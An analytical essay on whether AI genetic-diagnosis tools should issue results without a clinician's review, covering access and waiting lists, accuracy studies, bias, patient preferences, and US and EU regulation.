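Suppose the 1,000 patients in the invented clinic are on a two-year waiting list, and the tool sends its diagnoses straight to them. At the moderate threshold, 180 people learn the right diagnosis up to two years early, 70 receive a wrong one and 750 wait as before. Patients benefit overall if a wrong diagnosis does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as an early right one does good. At the strict threshold, 120 people receive the right diagnosis and 8 a wrong one, which raises that limit to 15 times. On these figures, a tool can fall short of the 99% standard and still be better than waiting.

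The calculation assumes that everyone stays in the queue for a geneticist, who eventually sees the people with wrong diagnoses. Where there is no specialist, a mistake could last for life and spread to relatives. The access argument is strongest in those places because patients have no alternative, but the objection to it is also strongest there because nobody is likely to correct the error.

The published waits are mostly for appointments, and issuing a report without a clinician's signature would not shorten them. To save the six months between Nora's referral and her blood test, her paediatrician would have to order the genome sequencing herself, and a specialist in another city could still review the result. In Nora's case, most of the gain in access comes from changing who can order the test.

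Faster diagnosis can also shift the wait to a later stage of care. Solomon describes a patient's route that includes brain scans, conversations with relatives and referral to a neurologist. A laboratory may also need to confirm the variant and test the parents. If a tool produces diagnoses faster than these services can take patients, families will know the name of the disease but still wait for care. Knowing the name may help them get school support or find other families, but their health will benefit less than the time saved in diagnosis suggests.

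Patients with the worst access may also get the least accurate answers. The National Society of Genetic Counselors summarises a study that translated descriptions of 40 genetic disorders into dozens of languages. Language models' accuracy varied substantially with the language, translation method and model. A tool that works well in English could give worse advice to a family whose language already makes it hard to see a specialist.

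Researchers could run the trials that Solomon wants among people on waiting lists. They could give a random half of the volunteers the tool's answer at once, while everyone kept their appointment. When the geneticists saw both groups, the researchers could compare how many people in each had received correct care, unnecessary treatment or false reassurance in the meantime. This would measure the benefit of an early answer and the harm of a wrong one, both of which are assumptions in the calculation above.

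### Finding children nobody has referred

Some patients are not on a waiting list because no doctor has suspected a genetic disease. ThinkRare, an algorithm developed at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) in Ottawa, looks for these patients by continuously searching the hospital's electronic records for patterns that experts chose as signs of a possible genetic condition. When it finds a match, it alerts the child's care team and recommends a review and possible referral for testing.

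The CHEO Research Institute (2026) reports that doctors have referred 41 children for genetic testing this way, and that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. Spichak reports 21 diagnoses, which implies that about 30 children had results. One of the diagnosed children, Antony, learned at age ten that he had the extremely rare Chung-Jansen syndrome. Testing then showed that his brothers and mother had it too, and the family gained access to school support they had been unable to get before.

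A yield of 70% is remarkable, but it applies only to children whose doctors acted on an alert and whose tests were complete. It doesn't measure how many alerts doctors dismissed or how many affected children the algorithm missed. The algorithm's developers say it finds the easier cases, because much of the useful information is in doctors' notes that it cannot yet read. They plan to add language models to read these notes. They also acknowledge that the records may be poorer for children who are not white or who live in rural areas.

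ThinkRare is good evidence that AI can find patients whom no geneticist has seen, but it doesn't diagnose them or predict which disease a child may have. Specialists still examine and test the children, and a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary review or test. The search can run without human approval because a person decides what to do next.

Wider searches would put more pressure on those specialists. *An algorithm to identify patients aged 0–3 with rare genetic disorders* describes PheIndex, which flagged 1,088 children among 93,154 births. Some already had a diagnosis, but if all 1,088 needed an appointment, they would fill one American geneticist's new-patient slots for about 84 weeks. Other Canadian children's hospitals are preparing to use ThinkRare and will need enough clinic time to see the children it finds.

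### Patients who take their genomes to a chatbot

Some patients already use AI to interpret their DNA without asking a clinic first. Fidji Simo, a part-time adviser to OpenAI whose doctors had missed her illness, used ChatGPT to analyse her whole-genome sequencing results, according to To Vima. She also used it to think of tests to discuss with her doctor. Simo is not a typical patient, and nobody knows how many others do the same. Blease, who surveyed American patients with rare diseases and parents of affected children, notes that earlier research mostly examined clinicians' use of these tools.

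Finlayson and Rehm expect the practice to become common. Their 2026 commentary, *When Genomic Reanalysis Leaves the Laboratory*, starts from the Boston study. According to NSGC's summary, the study's diagnoses came "with minimal expert input." That phrase could mislead a patient, because experts had to check every suggestion. OpenAI says the model did not diagnose any patient.

Parents who upload Nora's results to a chatbot would have none of that support. The chatbot might identify her NIPBL variant, or it might attribute all her symptoms to her single cystic fibrosis variant. The parents would also have to describe her symptoms in their own words, and Solomon says language models struggle with such descriptions. He cites two cases outside genetics in which unsupervised advice went badly. One person spent a long time in hospital after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, and another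 delayed getting care for a stroke because a chatbot had reassured them.

Finlayson and Rehm propose frameworks for protecting privacy, sharing data and having accredited services interpret what the AI finds. Privacy is unusually difficult here because a genome also reveals information about relatives, who may not have agreed to the upload. Sharing data could help other patients, since a laboratory may need to find a variant in a second family before it can classify it. If accredited services interpreted the findings, the chatbot's answer would again be a lead for a specialist to check.

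This is a sensible compromise, but it would need a lot of specialist time. The Boston model usually produced two to six candidate variants per family, so laboratories would have 2,000 to 6,000 variants to assess for every 1,000 families. Even at half an hour per variant, that would take 1,000 to 3,000 hours. At the Boston rate, laboratories would confirm about 48 diagnoses.

If families cannot get or afford confirmation of a chatbot's diagnosis, some will act on the diagnosis anyway. A parent who stops looking for other causes, or decides against another pregnancy, has then relied on a diagnosis that no clinician reviewed, even though it didn't come from a hospital. A ban on unreviewed laboratory reports would not prevent this. Quick and affordable confirmation might, so specialists could protect patients more by handling these requests than by doing some of their routine checking.

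### The *JAMA* essay and the doctors' reply

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, made a more direct case for autonomous AI in *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians working with or without AI in tasks that depend on thinking rather than physical skill. These include taking a history, making a diagnosis and choosing tests. The four writers predict that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical work by 2030.

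Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes two studies in which AI diagnosed complex cases more accurately than physicians. In one, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In the other, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians, and at lower cost. The physicians in the Microsoft study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the result is weak evidence of how AI would compare with a geneticist who can use all three.

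In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is impressive, but insulin dosing is a narrow task in which blood sugar readings soon show whether a dose is working. Nora's parents would have no similar way to check her diagnosis.

Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that doctors who correct an AI that is right 99.9% of the time can introduce errors of their own. At that accuracy, even the careful reviewer from the invented clinic, who catches two thirds of errors and overturns 2% of right answers, would overturn about 30 right answers for every error caught. To improve on the tool, that reviewer would have to overturn fewer than one right answer in 1,500. But the argument depends on the tool being that accurate,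 and no tool for genetic diagnosis has come close to 99.9% in a realistic test.

Most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations, by its own account, and the cardiologist Eric Topol replied that its central claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing in real clinics and says a lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment is holding it back. He also says that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients, which makes it hard to compare them fairly with AI. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement are another reason for caution.

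The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework the same week. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes its chief executive, John Whyte, asking whether anyone with chest pain would want to be treated by a language model in an emergency room. This is a weak reply to the essay, which is about cognitive tasks and accepts that physical procedures still need people. Whyte's stronger argument is that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The AMA's framework makes physicians responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. Nora's parents would still face such decisions even if the report were perfectly accurate.

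His reply still doesn't show that a physician should have to approve the report first. A laboratory could release an accurate result automatically, and a doctor could then help the family decide what to do about it. To defend review of the diagnosis itself, the AMA would need evidence that reviewers catch enough errors to outweigh the correct answers they overturn.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that his son Neal runs. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Khosla discloses an investment in a start-up co-founded by his son, where doctors still supervise the AI assistants. The AMA's members would lose work if the essay proved right. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority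 over AI recommendations. The survey is good evidence of what physicians want, but not of what is safest for patients.

### Is a diagnosis like a car journey?

Solomon compares AI in medicine with self-driving cars. He says that self-driving cars are safer overall than cars driven by people, despite some well-publicised failures, and will probably take over even though many people don't want to use them. The comparison makes the fair point that a system can make mistakes, including some that a person would not, and still do less harm than the people it replaces. Emanuel expects the public to resist this reasoning, because people forgive a death caused by a person more readily than one caused by a machine.

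The comparison with self-driving cars fails on safety records. Developers can count a car's crashes per mile across all its journeys on real roads, and a crash is usually obvious at once. Genetic tools have mostly been tested on solved cases, which don't show how the tools perform when the diagnosis is not yet known. A wrong genetic diagnosis may also go unnoticed for years. Without a way to find such errors, a laboratory could release thousands of reports and still not know whether its tool was safer than a geneticist.

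The two kinds of human backup also differ in how much time they have to act. A passenger who has stopped watching the road may be unable to take over in the second before a crash, so a human backup can offer little protection. A geneticist usually has days to examine a report before anyone acts on it. Critically ill newborns are an exception, but for a child like Nora, a day of review would add very little to a process that took 29 months.

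Solomon's case is in one respect stronger than the analogy suggests, because someone who distrusts a self-driving car can usually find a human driver, but a family in Wyoming may not find a geneticist. Solomon sees a different weakness in his comparison. Unlike a car journey, genetic care involves many separate services, and patients may want AI for some and a person for others. They might be happy to use software to arrange a referral or dispute an insurer's decision, but still want a geneticist to examine their child.

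## What is the case for keeping a clinician?

The case for keeping a clinician also begins with the physical examination. Ellen Wright Clayton, a paediatrician and lawyer at Vanderbilt University, stated her position in the title of a 2025 article in *JAMA Pediatrics*, "Clinicians have crucial roles in diagnosis in an AI world". Even Solomon cites her article, once when he concedes that AI could not soon take over the whole clinical workflow and again when he says that patients may need a human geneticist to examine them.

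Diagnostic software relies on someone to examine the patient, ask about relatives and decide which features are worth recording. That decision matters because most two-year-olds have a few oddities that mean nothing, such as a crooked toe or a run of ear infections, and a program that receives all of them may base its diagnosis on one.

### What happens when patients describe themselves

In *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (2024), Kendall Flaharty, Solomon and colleagues tested how much the description of symptoms affects a language model's diagnosis. They gave models three to five common symptoms for each of 63 genetic conditions, drawn from textbooks and similar references, and asked them to name the condition. GPT-4 did best, with about 90% right. When the researchers replaced the medical terms with everyday ones, such as "a big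 head" for "macrocephaly", only three of the 11 models did significantly worse.

The results were very different when patients at the US National Institutes of Health wrote about their own conditions, in anything from a sentence to a few paragraphs. The best model named the right condition 21% of the time and the worst 1%, according to NHGRI's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions*.

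The drop from 90% to 21% exaggerates the effect of how patients write, because many of these patients had extremely rare conditions. But the models did better when the researchers wrote standard questions about the same conditions, so rarity can't explain the whole drop. NHGRI suggests that the varied phrasing and format lowered the models' accuracy. The choice of symptoms probably matters too, because whoever writes a textbook-style question picks the few that point to the disease, and a patient can't be expected to know which those are.

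Those models are now old, but there is also evidence of a gap with a newer one. In *Can Large Language Models Diagnose Primary Immunodeficiency from Patient-Described Symptoms?*, Reteig, Woloshin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on symptom descriptions from interviews with 21 patients with primary immunodeficiency, a group of mostly inherited disorders that weaken the immune system. GPT-5.2 recognised the condition from the patients' own words in only 7 of the 21 cases (33%). In the team's earlier work, GPT-4o had recognised it in 96% of cases from histories written by physicians.

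With so few patients, the true figure could be anywhere from about 17% to 55%, and the team did not run both models on both kinds of description. Still, a gap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better. GPT-5.2 also raised a general concern about the immune system in 17 of the 21 cases, which falls well short of a diagnosis but could prompt a useful referral.

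### Could the software gather its own evidence?

A conversation can draw out facts that a written summary leaves out. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a man of 34 who had suffered attacks of fever and severe abdominal pain since early childhood, which almost three decades of investigations had not explained. In June 2025 he began describing his symptoms to DeepSeek, a publicly available language model, which at first ranked urinary, infectious and digestive causes as most likely. He then told it that his scans were normal and that a blood marker of inflammation rose sharply during attacks. When he added that each attack ended completely after about four days, the model's leading diagnosis became familial Mediterranean fever, an inherited disease that causes repeated bouts of inflammation. A genetic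 test found two harmful variants, and specialists later confirmed the diagnosis.

This success is striking, and the patient supplied the decisive fact himself. But doctors had performed the scans and blood tests that helped the model discard its first ideas. We can also learn little from one success about how often such conversations end in a wrong answer. Pauz and colleagues cite two comparisons involving the same disease in which language models were right 30% to 65% of the time and physicians 70% to 90%.

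Software can collect some physical evidence too. To Vima reports that Rachel Hinken, whose doctors kept telling her that her small, late-talking son would catch up, uploaded his photograph to Face2Gene. The app returned a strong match for a type of trichorhinophalangeal syndrome. But feeling for an enlarged liver or testing a floppy child's reflexes requires a hands-on examination, which a general practitioner or a trained nurse can do. This is a reason to keep someone with clinical skill near the patient, though not necessarily a geneticist.

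The person who gathers the evidence is also not necessarily the best judge of it. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested two language models on the standard intake summaries of 90 patients whom the network eventually diagnosed. GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of them, compared with 5.6% for the physicians' original review. This may overstate the model's advantage, because it could have learned of diseases that researchers described after some of those reviews. In another test, described in Salisbury's Take, language models beat board-certified geneticists by a wide margin on 40 prepared cases, into which the researchers had already written the family history.

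These results suggest that people should collect the facts and software should propose the diagnosis. If somebody reviews the answer, it should be the clinician who examined the patient, because she can see when the software has misread her notes or given weight to something she thought trivial.

### A wrong diagnosis that looks right

A second reason to keep a clinician is that a false genetic diagnosis can go unnoticed while a whole family acts on it. Leo, another invented child, is three and says very few words, but has no unusual physical features. A program reads his genome, but not his parents' genomes, and ranks a variant in NIPBL first. The variant has three points, which makes it a VUS, as Nora's was before the laboratory tested her parents. The program reports Cornelia de Lange syndrome anyway, and nobody reviews the report.

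In fact, the variant is harmless, and Leo inherited it from his healthy father. His delay comes from a recessive metabolic disease that doctors can treat if they start early. The program missed it because one of Leo's two faulty gene copies has a deletion that its software did not detect.

Leo continues to develop slowly, which is what his doctors expect of a child with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. They stop looking for other causes, and he misses the period when treatment would have helped most.

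Then Leo's mother becomes pregnant again. The baby has a one in four chance of having Leo's disease. But she hears that another affected child is unlikely, because Cornelia de Lange syndrome usually comes from a new variant. To be safe, she asks for a prenatal test for the NIPBL variant, which the fetus has a one in two chance of inheriting from the father. If the two genes are inherited independently, there are four possible outcomes.

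| Result of the prenatal test | Fetus has Leo's disease | Fetus does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| NIPBL variant found | 1 in 8 | 3 in 8 |
| NIPBL variant not found | 1 in 8 | 3 in 8 |

The test is no better than chance. Three times in eight it labels a healthy fetus as affected, and the parents may end the pregnancy. One time in eight it reassures them about a fetus that has the disease. The father's siblings may carry the variant too, and that could affect their own decisions about having children. Testing the father at any point would reveal the mistake, but nothing in the report would make anyone doubt it.

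A defender of automation can fairly answer that Leo needed a better program more than a doctor. A rule that blocks any diagnosis based on a VUS would have stopped the report, and software would apply it every time. Doctors without genetics training also sometimes misread these results. But the rule would not catch a harmless variant that the program or a public archive had wrongly classified as likely pathogenic. A geneticist might still notice that Leo has none of the features that made the same diagnosis convincing in Nora.

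It is also hard to measure how often a program makes such mistakes with a very rare disease. Suppose it correctly diagnoses all five patients available for a test. Its true failure rate for that disease could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below about 1% would take roughly 300 patients, all correctly diagnosed. If the disease affects one newborn in a million, it would take roughly 80 years for that many patients to be born in the United States.

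Geneticists face the same shortage of cases, and nobody tests them on 300 patients either, but an individual geneticist is less likely than a program to repeat the same mistake many times. If one person in 2,000 carries a harmless variant that the program treats as a cause of disease, a laboratory that sequences 100,000 people a year could send the same false diagnosis to 50 families. Once somebody discovers the program's error, however, the laboratory can search its records and contact all 50 families, whereas mistakes by many different doctors are much harder to trace. Laboratories therefore have a good reason to keep records that make such a search possible, whoever signs the reports.

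Some decisions based on a diagnosis cannot be undone. Stephen Kingsmore, whose team set a record in 2021 by diagnosing a genetic disease in 13.5 hours, told EMJ (2025) that a diagnosis helps the parents of a critically ill newborn decide how long intensive care should continue. A review that took a week would do harm. But if the diagnosis is wrong, parents could agree to stop treating a baby who might have recovered, so an urgent check by a clinician within hours seems worth the delay.

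### Does a reviewer correct bias or share it?

Average accuracy can hide much worse results for some groups. One cause is the population data that laboratories use to judge variants. A variant found in only one population might be carried by 1 in 1,000 people there, which is far too common for a variant that causes a severe dominant disease of childhood. A database with 50,000 people from this population would almost certainly include the variant and show that it is harmless. A database with only 500 of them would have a 61% chance of missing it (0.999 to the power of 500). The variant would then earn two points for being absent because researchers had sampled too few people.

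Mighton and colleagues found that patients from neglected ancestries already receive a VUS more often. Facial analysis software has a similar weakness. Marius George Linguraru, who develops such software at Children's National Hospital in Washington, told Open Access Government that race and ethnicity influence facial appearance, and that a shortage of reference data makes genetic conditions harder to identify early across diverse populations.

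A human reviewer often shares these biases. A laboratory specialist consults the same population databases as the program, and laboratories like hers supplied the ClinVar classifications from which DiagAI learned several wrong answers. A geneticist who trained mainly on photographs of European children may also miss a syndrome in an African child. If a reviewer and the program learned from the same examples, her agreement adds little evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

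A clinician can correct the bias when she has information that the program lacks. She can look at the parents and see that a broad nose or widely spaced eyes run in the family, or test them for the variant. She can also find that the database contains hardly anyone of the child's ancestry and discount its evidence. Software could do part of this, for instance by awarding the two points only when the database includes enough people from the relevant population. A developer who measured accuracy separately for each ancestry would have a better chance of finding and fixing the problem than a hospital that trusted its reviewers to notice it.

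Language creates a different problem. *Disparate Language and Model Effects on AI-Based Translation and Recognition of Genetic Conditions* (2026), the study that NSGC summarises, tested whether six models could identify 40 conditions from translated descriptions. Duong and colleagues translated the descriptions into 191 languages with conventional translation software and into 93 with language models. They excluded translations that kept the English medical terms, which left 139 and 70 languages respectively.

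Accuracy differed significantly between conditions and between languages. Some models were more affected than others by a language's script and by how common the language was in training sources. Adapting the translations for selected languages did not help the three models the team tried it on.

A larger study found much smaller differences between languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* describes a test of two models on 4,917 published cases in ten languages. The right disease came first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine. The two findings are compatible because the larger study covered only ten languages and drew on the HPO, whose standard terms have established translations, while Duong's team used machine translation and included many languages that are rare in models' training data. A family that speaks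 one of the ten languages may lose little accuracy, provided somebody first converts its account into standard terms.

The geneticist who reviews a diagnosis may not speak the family's language. If the hospital uses translation software for the consultation and it mistranslates a symptom, she and the diagnostic program will both rely on the mistranslation, and her review will not catch the error. According to Public Health Post's *When AI Translations Fall Short*, professional interpreters do better than AI in less common languages. For families who speak these languages, hiring an interpreter might prevent more wrong diagnoses than adding a second geneticist.

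### What patients say they want

Even an accurate diagnosis can require difficult conversations. When the laboratory tested Nora's parents, it also checked that they were her biological parents. If her father had not been, someone would have had to decide whom to tell, and how. The same tests might show that Nora's mother carries a variant that raises the mother's own risk of cancer. Because families cannot unlearn a result, they need to decide what they want to know before anyone takes blood.

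NSGC (2025) reports two studies of patients' views, both presented at its annual conference. The first was part of GC-PRO, a trial that examines which parts of a genetic counselling session matter most. It recruited patients from two academic health centres and a telehealth company, and surveyed them before and after their appointments. Of 383 who answered the question, 358 (93.5%) said they could not have got the same information from an AI chatbot, and 342 of 380 (90%) said the same of online videos. The researchers also interviewed 135 patients, of whom 127 said they would prefer not to use a chatbot. The other eight would use one for background education or the practical details of testing.

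In the second study, a team at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston surveyed 61 patients and parents who had received counselling at 12 clinics. Almost three quarters had used a chatbot, but only 26% had used one for health questions. Of the 51 who gave an opinion, 41 (80%) disagreed that a chatbot could replace a counselling appointment. Respondents valued empathy and worried about accuracy and privacy. One patient did not trust AI "to be honest about what it doesn't know".

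Patients clearly preferred a counsellor, but the studies asked only people who had already seen one. The studies did not include families still waiting for an appointment, for whom a chatbot might be the only option. The patients were also mostly imagining how a chatbot would perform. They rejected videos almost as often as chatbots, even though a video cannot answer questions, so many may have been objecting to the absence of a person rather than judging what AI can do.

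Solomon doubts that such preferences will last. He cites a poll, more than a year old when he wrote, that found 17% of American adults, and 25% of those under 30, used chatbots for health information at least monthly. In one study he cites, AI's answers to medical questions on a Reddit forum were rated more accurate and more empathetic than physicians' answers. In another, cancer patients found a chatbot's replies more empathetic. Yet he acknowledges evidence that patients distrust advice from AI and prefer to receive results from a doctor.

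Chatbots can also supply much of the knowledge a counsellor needs. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease common in southern China, where counsellors are scarce. All four models answered more than 90% of the true-or-false and single-choice questions correctly. They are accurate enough to be useful for explaining how the disease is inherited, but the test does not show that they could help a couple who disagree about whether to continue a pregnancy.

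### Counselling and diagnosis are separate jobs

Neither patient study covered who should make the diagnosis. A patient who wants a counsellor to explain her result may not care whether a geneticist or a program produced it. Patients today rarely meet the laboratory scientist who classifies their variants, and few ask who that is. A health service could therefore give every family a long conversation with a counsellor and still issue AI diagnoses without a clinician's review.

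Patients' trust may nevertheless depend on a clinician's support for the diagnosis. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, which brings together interview studies from across medicine, found that people saw clinicians as overseers of AI and considered their endorsement crucial to patients' trust. But an endorsement can mislead parents if a counsellor hands over an AI report she is not qualified to assess, because they may reasonably assume she has checked it.

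The man with familial Mediterranean fever needed a clinician more for his treatment than for his diagnosis. DeepSeek had suggested doses of colchicine, the standard drug, but repeatedly advised him to see a specialist before starting it. He bought the drug in Egypt and took it without supervision. His attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes rose, and he had to stop the drug and then restart it at half the dose under medical supervision. Pauz and colleagues conclude that a general warning to see a specialist may not be enough when it comes with a confident diagnosis and a dose.

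Counselling can catch a wrong diagnosis if the counsellor has the authority to act on her doubts. She might ask Leo's parents whether anyone had examined him for the features of Cornelia de Lange syndrome, or whether the laboratory had tested them too. A no to either question would give her a reason to hold the report and call a geneticist. If her instructions are only to explain the result, she will pass the wrong diagnosis on to the parents.

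## What do regulators and professional bodies allow now?

As of October 2026, neither United States federal law nor European Union law has a general ban on issuing a genetic diagnosis that nobody has reviewed, but both make it difficult. An American company would normally need a regulator's permission to sell software for this purpose. A European laboratory would usually need the patient's explicit consent, and in Germany a doctor would still have to deliver the result.

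### The American test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software intended to diagnose disease. In December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets that exemption. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignored it would be taking a risk.

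*2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript published by the consultancy Innolitics, lists four conditions, all of which software must meet to fall outside device regulation.

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a measuring instrument.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published studies.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
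4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Most of the genetic tools fail the first condition because FDA counts DNA sequences, and the variant files that laboratories produce from them, as patterns. Exomiser, DiagAI and Talos all interpret such files, so on FDA's reading they function as devices even when a specialist checks every result. Face2Gene also fails because it analyses photographs, and FDA counts any photograph analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image, even an ordinary family photograph.

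Whether a program qualifies for the exemption can depend on what data it receives. DeepRare might qualify if Nora's geneticist gives it only a list of symptoms and receives a ranked list of diseases with references, but it can't if she adds the variant file. Exempt software may still use a genetic result that a laboratory has already interpreted. One of FDA's examples reads a woman's BRCA1 status, which affects her risk of breast cancer, from her medical record and suggests more frequent mammograms. FDA therefore regulates software that does the laboratory specialist's job of interpreting variants.

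The third condition favours lists over single answers. The FDA treats a specific diagnosis as a directive, but it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is a program that offers a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, and leaves a professional to review, revise and finalise it. A program that sent a diagnosis straight to Nora's parents would not qualify, because software that makes recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device.

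Consumer chatbots are harder to classify. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the guidance for concentrating on tools for professionals. Device law depends largely on what the maker intends a product to do, so it may not cover a general chatbot that isn't presented as a diagnostic tool, even if parents upload a genome to it.

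### What FDA means by a review

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, which data they used to build it and how it performed in clinical studies. They should identify groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or highly variable. The output should also list missing patient information. In Leo's case, it should include a warning to his doctor that the analysis had no DNA from his parents. That warning might have been enough to prompt the test that exposed the error.

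FDA gives automation bias as one reason for these requirements, and it includes in that bias failing to act when the software gives no prompt. But the condition requires only that a professional *can* check the recommendation, not evidence that professionals do check it or that they catch more errors than they introduce. The physicians in Chanda's study could read the passages that CORA cited, and their review still made its results worse.

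Urgent decisions automatically fail the condition because FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. According to Covington, the 2026 guidance moved this rule from the third condition to the fourth without changing FDA's overall approach, and it still doesn't define when a decision becomes time-critical. A genome result for a newborn in intensive care would probably count as time-critical, but Nora's would not.

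Software that fails the test for the exemption is still legal, but it counts as a device and its maker must meet the device rules. For a diagnostic tool of this kind, that would normally mean obtaining FDA's authorisation. FDA can authorise a device that works without a clinician, since American device law requires a human in the loop only for the exemption.

### Tests that a laboratory develops itself

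A laboratory may have another way to avoid FDA review. Many genetic tests are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. FDA mostly left these tests unregulated until May 2024, when it issued a rule to regulate them as devices. It did this by adding a phrase to the legal definition of diagnostic products, so that the definition expressly covered those made by laboratories.

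On 31 March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck the rule down. The agency chose not to appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for transfusion medicine, had opposed the rule because of its cost to laboratories and its possible effects on innovation and patient care. FDA deleted the added phrase from the definition on 19 September, as recorded in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025).

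According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, laboratories can therefore keep using laboratory developed tests without FDA clearance or approval, provided the tests meet the definition. A laboratory that wrote its own program to classify variants and issue reports could argue that the program was part of its test. A company selling the same program to other laboratories would have a much weaker argument. The court did not consider AI that issues diagnoses, so a laboratory relying on its ruling would take a legal risk. If the argument succeeded, a program could be used on patients before any outside regulator had examined its accuracy.

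Laboratory law would still apply. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* sets out the conditions that every laboratory must meet to test human specimens under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* makes the director responsible for the laboratory's overall operation, including employing people who are competent to perform the tests and to report results "promptly, accurately and proficiently". The director can delegate many of these duties, but only to people with the required qualifications.

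These provisions are written for laboratories run by people, but they don't require a person to review each genetic report. CLIA does require a qualified person to sign every tissue pathology report, such as a biopsy report, under section 493.1273, but it has no equivalent rule for DNA sequencing. A director could therefore argue that it is enough to validate the program, employ competent staff and remain responsible for the reports it issues. Laboratories already release many routine blood results after software checks them against preset limits, and people review only the exceptions.

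Unlike a potassium level, however, a genetic diagnosis is an interpretation. CLIA's validation rules deal mainly with whether a test measures correctly. Leo's program could meet that requirement because it read his NIPBL variant accurately, even though it wrongly identified the variant as the cause of his illness.

Accrediting bodies and states can add stricter requirements, including signatures. The ACMG's view that a board-certified specialist should interpret the results is professional guidance, not federal law.

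### State laws passed in 2026

State legislatures have written more explicit rules about human review. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes new laws that limit autonomous clinical decision-making, require providers to tell patients about AI or get their consent, and restrict the use of AI in therapy. Little of this activity was about genetics. Manatt's *The Six AI Policy Issues From Q1 That Matter Most* (2026) found that laws on clinical AI in early 2026 focused particularly on mental health.

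The most specific rules cover insurance decisions. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) includes Alabama's SB 63, which took effect on 1 October. Insurers there can't let AI alone decide whether to cover a patient's care, and their decisions should reflect the patient's own circumstances. If Nora lived in Alabama, a person would have to take part in deciding whether her insurer paid for genome sequencing, but the law would not govern whether a person or AI interpreted her genome.

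A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, allows health care practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they act within their licence, tell patients about it and review the records that the AI creates. A geneticist in Texas therefore could not forward an AI diagnosis without reading it. Because the law is addressed to practitioners, it is less clear what it requires when a laboratory's software produces the report and no practitioner has used AI.

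Older laws may matter more than any of these. States allow only licensed people to practise medicine, which they usually define to include diagnosing disease. A company that sent diagnoses directly to patients could be accused of practising without a licence, even if the FDA had allowed it to sell the software. Laboratories have traditionally avoided this problem by reporting results to a doctor, who makes the diagnosis.

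Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* (2026) tells health care providers to build the required human review into their workflows. The law firm also warns that under most state laws, the organisation using an AI tool is responsible even if it bought the tool from someone else. On the separate question of compensation, Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that no state bill on liability for harm caused by AI had passed when it was published.

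Some states, including Utah and Texas, also run regulatory "sandboxes", in which developers can test new AI under supervision before wider use. A sandbox could be a sensible place for the prospective trial that genetic tools still lack, but a state can relax only its own rules, so the FDA's would still apply.

The state rules may not last. A presidential order in December 2025 directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considers too burdensome, and the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. As of Manatt Health's review, the Commerce Department had not published its evaluation. Manatt suggests, however, that the order contributed to a lawsuit in Colorado. The state has since replaced its general AI law with a new version.

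### Human oversight in European law

The European Union regulates diagnostic software both as a medical product and as AI. Its In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers software that interprets results from human samples. The regulation puts human genetic tests in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, and an independent assessor must examine these products before manufacturers can sell them. The manufacturer must prove that the product works as claimed for its intended patients. An autonomous product could in principle meet that requirement.

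Under Article 5 of the regulation, hospitals can also make tests for their own use without the independent assessment if they have a suitable quality system and meet other conditions. As in the United States, a program that a hospital builds for itself gets less outside scrutiny than one it buys.

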